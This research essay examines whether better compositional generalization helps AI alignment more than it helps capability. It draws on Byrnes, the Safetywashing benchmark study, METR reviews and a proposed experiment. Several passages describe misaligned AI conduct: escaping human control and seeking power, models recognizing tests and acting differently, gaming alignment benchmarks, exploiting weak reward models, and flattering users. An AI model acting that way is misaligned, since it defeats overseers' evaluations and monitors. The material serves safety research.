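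A person can be firmly against making a deadly virus without knowing how to make one. If an AI's values work the same way, they already cover many things it cannot yet do. There is limited evidence for this view. Sun and colleagues trained models to judge answers to easy mathematics problems, and these models also helped select answers to hard ones.

However, a judge that works well on ordinary cases may fail when another system searches for its mistakes. Millidge acknowledges that an AI trained against a much weaker reward model could find outcomes that the reward model wrongly scores as good. Some reward models also respond to superficial features of the wording. Better compositional generalization might help a judge assess unfamiliar plans, but it might also help the AI find bad plans that the judge would approve.

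*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a different reason for optimism: an AI's motives may not have to resemble human ones to be safe. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, yet they can still be reliable enough. If a mix of strange drives produces good conduct in current systems, a similar mix might do so in more powerful ones. This argument depends on how well current systems behave, and Redwood Research's observations weaken it.

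### AI systems that create new situations

Steven Byrnes's January 2025 reconciliation depends on how much an AI learns without people. He identified three ingredients of independent progress: coming up with ideas, judging which ones make sense, and building on those that do. Humans have all three and used them to get from stone tools to nuclear weapons while their brains stayed roughly the same.

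Byrnes imagines a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. She gave them a taste for sugar and a love of wide views, which led them to good food and useful lookout points. She tested her design in Africa at the time, found that it worked, and left. When she comes back, people are drinking Coca-Cola and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. People still have the same drives, but they have invented new ways to satisfy them.

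An AI that made its own discoveries could surprise its developers in the same way. Millidge's argument works if the AI has a robust wish to be helpful, because it can apply that wish to each new discovery. Byrnes doubts that the wish would stay the same as the AI's ideas and options changed. People can correct an AI while they take part in every step, but Byrnes expects this to end once AI systems can do all three things by themselves.

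Byrnes is also unsure whether an AI can be inventive about its assigned task without becoming inventive about its own desires. He thinks this is neither safe by default nor hopeless. The humans in his story had no supervisor for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can inspect a model and intervene. He accepts that this difference matters but doubts that testing before release can predict how an AI's values will develop over years of learning.

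One reader objected that the designer gave humans only a few crude drives, while language models learn from court decisions, philosophy and millions of personal stories. The reader also expected AI to improve gradually, which would give developers time to fix problems. Byrnes replied that gradual improvement from more computing power is a separate matter, because human knowledge exploded without any increase in brain size. The first objection is stronger, but it mainly supports the claim that AI systems will understand human values, which Soares does not dispute.

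Byrnes judged that public models at the time did not yet combine the three ingredients to any significant degree. AI systems have since become much more autonomous, so his question is more urgent.

Compositional generalization could affect both sides of this disagreement. It would help an AI apply a value such as honesty to new combinations of familiar things. But it would also help the AI invent things, and some of these, like the vase, would have no counterpart in its training.

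### Training on rare, decisive situations

Developers could try to train models directly on the most important cases. In January 2026, *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposed training AI systems on decisions such as whether to escape human control, how to run the world if they had the chance, and how to think about their own goals. It also proposed varying the setting, so that a model would not learn to behave well in only one kind of conversation.

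The post explains the idea with a network that learns to recognize forks. If it has seen forks with three and five prongs, a fork with four is new but lies between familiar cases. A fork with six lies just outside them, and a wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below, is much further away. If a model trained only as a chatbot has to make decisions about the whole world, those decisions are similarly far from its training. A few well-chosen training examples might reduce that distance.

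In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's terms, this would give more weight to rare but serious requirements. It would also provide some of the information missing in cases like the vase. Bushnaq's objection about faulty rewards would still apply, because people would have to grade the answers, and they have no experience of an AI running the world.

The training could also backfire if it conflicted with everything else the model had learned. Suppose most of a model's training rewarded ruthless pursuit of power, and a final stage taught it to conclude that it was a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A model that reasoned well might decide that this conclusion was a mistake.

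Another objection is that such training may teach models to recognize tests. A chatbot rarely has a real opportunity to take over the world, so a scenario that offers one looks artificial. A commenter on the proposal said that Anthropic seemed to have tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being evaluated. The proposal's author found this worrying and suggested more varied settings as a partial remedy, but was not very confident that they would be enough.

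A model that is too suspicious might be safer in one respect. If it treated every high-stakes decision as a possible test, it might behave well in the real cases too. But this protection would disappear once the model became good at telling tests from reality, and general progress is likely to improve that skill.

If developers train on every decisive situation they can think of, they will also have none left to test whether the training worked. One compromise would be to hold back particular combinations of behavior and setting. For example, they could train a model to accept shutdown during medical research and to report its own mistakes during software work, then test whether it accepts shutdown during software work. This would directly measure compositional generalization of good conduct, provided that the model did not recognize the test.

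## Comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability

An advance that leads a model to accept shutdown in an unfamiliar kind of work may also make the model better at that work. Its value for alignment then depends on which change matters more. This is hard to measure because many safety tests also reward skill. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow models' general capability. The title is their term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

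### One score for capability

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models on 12 standard benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + w₁₂ × z₁₂

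Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first benchmark, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The researchers calculated the weights from the pattern of results instead of choosing them by hand. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model of the time, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

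For each safety benchmark, the researchers then ranked the models by safety and compared this ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

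| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that a judge prefers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
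| Avoiding ethical violations in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −53.0% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

GPQA is listed as a safety test. Its makers hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. But a model can also raise its score by knowing more science, and Jagadeesh and colleagues used it to measure capability in their work on good conduct. The biology result is negative by design, because a model loses points for every dangerous question it can answer.

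Two tests of the same property can give very different results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Suppose one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right on 60% and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first does better on a common measure called the Brier score, because that measure also rewards accuracy. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that does not reward accuracy.

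Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. They concluded that researchers should measure this overlap rather than rely on verbal arguments about which problems are separate from capability.

### What the correlations leave open

Capability and safety scores can be correlated across models even if neither affects the other. For example, companies that spend more on computing power may also spend more on safety training, so both scores would rise together.

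The correlation also reveals little about what a particular technique does. Suppose a technique adds ten points to every model's score on a safety test. The models stay in the same order, so the correlation stays the same, although every model has improved. To measure the technique's effect, researchers have to compare versions of one model with and without it. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can work but say that researchers often abandon them later. For example, early work on recognizing damaged images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted towards measures that did not.

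The sample was small too. One test of stereotypes had a correlation of 28.5%, but with only 26 models, the margin of error runs from roughly −12% to 61%. That range assumes the models are independent, although several came from the same family. It is therefore unclear whether some benchmarks have a "low" or "high" correlation, though this is clear for those near the top or bottom of the table.

Ren and colleagues are also sceptical of the distinction between losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal, which they list among the "dubious intuitive arguments" for working on alignment. But their benchmarks were not built to separate an intended goal from another that earned the same reward in training, the way moving the coin did in CoinRun, so their results can't show whether the distinction matters. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test come closest, because they measure what a model tends to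 do more than what it knows. More capable models did worse on both.

Another result hints that conduct behaves differently from skill. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models, the strongest common factor explained 28.2% of the variation in alignment tests, compared with 70.8% for capability here. This fits Soares's view that different skills improve together while goals do not. The support is weak, since 13 models from one company probably differ less in general than 26 models from many.

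The figures also describe models from 2024, and such correlations can change. ANLI, a set of language problems chosen to fool older models, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes another difficulty with newer models. AI companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. If it did, a benchmark could be unrelated to capability and still misrepresent how aligned a model is.

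### Which work to leave to others

Ren and colleagues conclude from their results that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models will still have. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so any safety property that improves with scale will probably improve without help. Their advice is a version of differential technological development, and it seems to count against working on compositional generalization, which has improved largely with scale.

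But they also suggest judging a technique by whether it makes a safety property improve automatically as models get larger. A technique that made honesty carry over to new domains more reliably as models grew would do well by this standard, even if it relied on compositional generalization.

In a 2020 overview of AI research areas, Andrew Critch reached a similar conclusion about out-of-distribution robustness, which aims to keep systems reliable when their surroundings change. He rated its helpfulness to existential safety (preventing risks comparable to human extinction) at 1 out of 10, and gave interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, an 8. He called the scores entirely subjective.

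One reason he gives is that companies cannot sell AI products that fail in new surroundings, so they already have strong incentives to make their products robust. He rated the area's neglect at 5 out of 10 in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and expected it to fall to 1 by 2030. He also thought the field paid too little attention to settings with many AI systems and institutions.

Critch still gave the area 4 out of 10 for educational value. If AI systems carry out an operation a million times, each instance has to be 99.99994% safe on average to give even a 55% chance that none causes a disaster. An operation that was safe in 1,000 controlled trials may become less safe as society changes, and robustness research at least teaches people to think about this.

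Robustness can still be useful for alignment despite Critch's low rating, which concerns existential safety. He argues that aligning one AI system with one person is not enough to achieve that. The commercial argument is also weaker for failures that customers don't see. Companies will fix a delivery robot that gets stuck in snow because customers notice. Customers are less likely to notice an unintended goal that shows only in rare combinations, and may not pay to have it removed. An advance that gave networks separate, readable parts would also count partly as interpretability, which Critch rated highly.

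Plaut doubts that anyone can fully separate safety from capability, because better generalization helps an AI agent both to do useful things and to avoid harmful ones. This is another reason he prefers cautious agents, which pursue a reward only when a harmful mistake is unlikely. On this view, researchers can still favour safety by choosing what the agent does when it is uncertain.

Nielsen doubts that differential technological development is a clear enough idea to guide such choices. A shield against nuclear missiles looks protective, but it could make its owner more willing to strike first. He often hears some people call a technology such as a brain-computer interface obviously protective and others call it obviously dangerous. Bostrom's original paper recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology. Nielsen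 suspects that few people would now call developing superintelligence early protective. He suggests that independent evaluators from varied backgrounds regularly reconsider whether a line of work reduces risk.

That advice suits compositional generalization because whether progress helps or hurts alignment may change as AI advances. When models could not reliably follow a new combination of instructions, better composition mainly prevented accidents. In an agent that can already carry out long projects, the same improvement may add more to what the agent could do with an unintended goal.

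Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a more selective approach in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. It recommends limiting the most dangerous capabilities and speeding up the most helpful. It considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying, because fully automating that research could make progress too fast for people to respond. Under the proposal, an international project would have a monopoly on large training runs aimed at that ability or at others with catastrophic potential, such as engineering pathogens. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase agreements to encourage AI for forecasting, policy advice and negotiating treaties.

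Forethought acknowledges that the rules might miss a dangerous capability and that someone might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. A reader asked where to draw the line between AI that can meaningfully do AI research and AI that cannot.

Compositional generalization makes that distinction harder to draw. A model that can combine facts about trade, weather and politics in new ways will make better forecasts, but the same skill would help it combine programming, statistics and chip design in AI research. Forethought's proposal therefore works better for particular applications than for a general skill that most of them rely on. Researchers could still influence which applications benefit first, for example by publishing training tasks for forecasting but not for AI research.

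### A simple model in years

A small model with invented numbers makes the trade-off more exact. Suppose dangerous capability is C = 4 years away and adequate alignment is A = 5 years away. There will then be a gap of A − C = 1 year in which dangerous systems exist without adequate alignment. A research project brings alignment forward by a = 0.5 years and dangerous capability forward by c = 0.2 years. The new gap is

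(5 − 0.5) − (4 − 0.2) = 0.7 years

The project has shortened the gap by a − c = 0.3 years, or almost four months. It helps only if a is greater than c, so if a is 0.5 years, the project lengthens the gap once c exceeds 0.5 years.

The capability might have come just as soon without the project. If the chance of this is p, the project's expected effect on the date of dangerous capability is only (1 − p) × c, and the gap shrinks by

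a − (1 − p) × c

With c = 0.2, the project helps whatever p is. A project with a larger effect on capability, say c = 0.8, lengthens the gap if the advance would not have happened otherwise. It helps only when p exceeds 1 − a/c, which is 37.5% here.

This calculation assumes that the alignment gain would not have come without the project. If the gain is a by-product of the same advance, a company that made the advance would also have produced the gain. The same discount then applies to both a and c, so the effect is (1 − p) × (a − c). The table compares the cases, with positive numbers meaning a shorter gap.

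| Chance that the capability would have come anyway | c = 0.2, alignment gain is extra | c = 0.8, alignment gain is extra | c = 0.8, alignment gain would have come too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 25% | 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.34 | −0.06 |

In the last column, the project never helps, no matter how likely the advance was. So the argument that "companies would have done it anyway" justifies only work whose benefit for alignment would not have come with the capability. Work on keeping harnesses readable may qualify, since companies will build harnesses anyway.

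The model leaves out a lot. Neither alignment nor dangerous capability arrives on a single date. Alignment researchers may also need capable models to study, so slowing capability could delay alignment too. Bringing dangerous capability forward also leaves governments less time to prepare, even if the gap doesn't change. The biggest problem is that nobody has measured a or c for any advance in compositional generalization.

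### Why the pace matters in late 2026

The model also treats C and A as fixed unless someone carries out the project, but AI systems now do some of the research that determines both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

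Uneven progress could change the gap considerably. If agents doubled the speed of all the remaining research in the example, C would fall to 2 years and A to 2.5, halving the gap to six months. If they doubled only the speed of capability research, C would fall to 2 years but A would stay at 5, and the gap would grow to three years. The second case is a concern because agents' alignment research may be hard to check, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

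Reviews by METR, which evaluates AI models, give another reason to care about c. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

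If AI agents are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, every gain in capability makes them less safe unless alignment or safeguards improve as well. An advance that makes agents better at combining skills could therefore reduce safety even if it also makes them somewhat better behaved.

The protection may already be weakening. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much more access for this second review, including extensive non-public data.

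It is also becoming harder to know how far away C is. In another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

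### An experiment that would measure both effects

Researchers could estimate how better compositional generalization affects safety and capability by changing only compositional generalization, then measuring conduct and skill in the same models. One way to improve it is to train with RL on whole tasks instead of single skills, as He and colleagues did. One group of models would train on whole tasks, and a baseline group would train on single skills. Both groups would start from the same model and use the same amount of computing power.

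Both groups would also receive the same training in good conduct, covering only some combinations of traits and domains. OpenAI's traits and domains form 180 pairs. The researchers might train on 60 pairs that together include every trait and every domain, then test on the other 120. If training on whole tasks helps combine good conduct with new domains, the first group should do better on those 120 pairs.

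That would show only what happens when the training rewards the right thing. Half the models in each group should therefore learn from a flawed reward. For example, they might train only on conversations in which the honest answer is also the one the user wants to hear, so that both honesty and flattery would be rewarded. The test would use new domains in which the honest answer is unwelcome. If the models trained on whole tasks flatter users in more of these domains than the baseline models do, better composition has spread the unintended goal.

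The researchers would need three kinds of measurement:

- **Skill:** performance on new whole tasks and on a broad set of benchmarks, with separate tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, because general capability is only a rough guide to these.
- **Conduct:** behaviour in the withheld pairs and in the situations that separate honesty from flattery.
- **Oversight:** how accurately people can forecast the models' choices, and how often a monitor that reads their written reasoning catches misconduct.

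A higher conduct score would not be enough to show that the technique favors safety, because greater capability alone might have raised it. The researchers could adapt the method of Ren and colleagues by training ordinary models of several sizes and plotting conduct against capability. In a made-up example, conduct rises by 5 points for each extra point of capability. A baseline model has a capability of 1 and a conduct score of 55, and training on whole tasks raises these to 2 and 58. An ordinary model with a capability of 2 would score 60, so the technique has improved conduct less than the same gain in capability normally would. If the conduct score had risen to 66, the technique would have improved conduct more than that gain normally would.

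The same plot could provide rough values for a and c. If the ordinary models would need three more months of typical progress to match the gain in dangerous abilities and six months to match the gain in conduct, c is about 0.25 years and a is about 0.5 years. However, no training experiment can measure whether the advance would have come anyway.

Jose and Stastny found that training runs can vary a lot, so each version would need several. Running each combination of two kinds of skill training and two kinds of reward five times would take 20 runs, plus the ordinary models for the plot. A separate team should write the tests and keep them out of training. Some tests should come from real use to make them harder for the models to recognize as tests.

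The closest experiments all differ from this one. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured both conduct and capability, but they changed the reward for conduct, not the models' ability to combine skills. Zhang and colleagues, and He and colleagues, improved that ability but didn't measure conduct. Askin and colleagues found only a correlation between how well a network had learned a task and how far misconduct spread.

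A first version could use small open models, like the 4-billion-parameter one He and colleagues trained, so that a university could afford 20 runs. If good and bad conduct both spread further in these models, researchers would have reason to repeat the experiment on larger ones, since the result could still change suddenly with scale.
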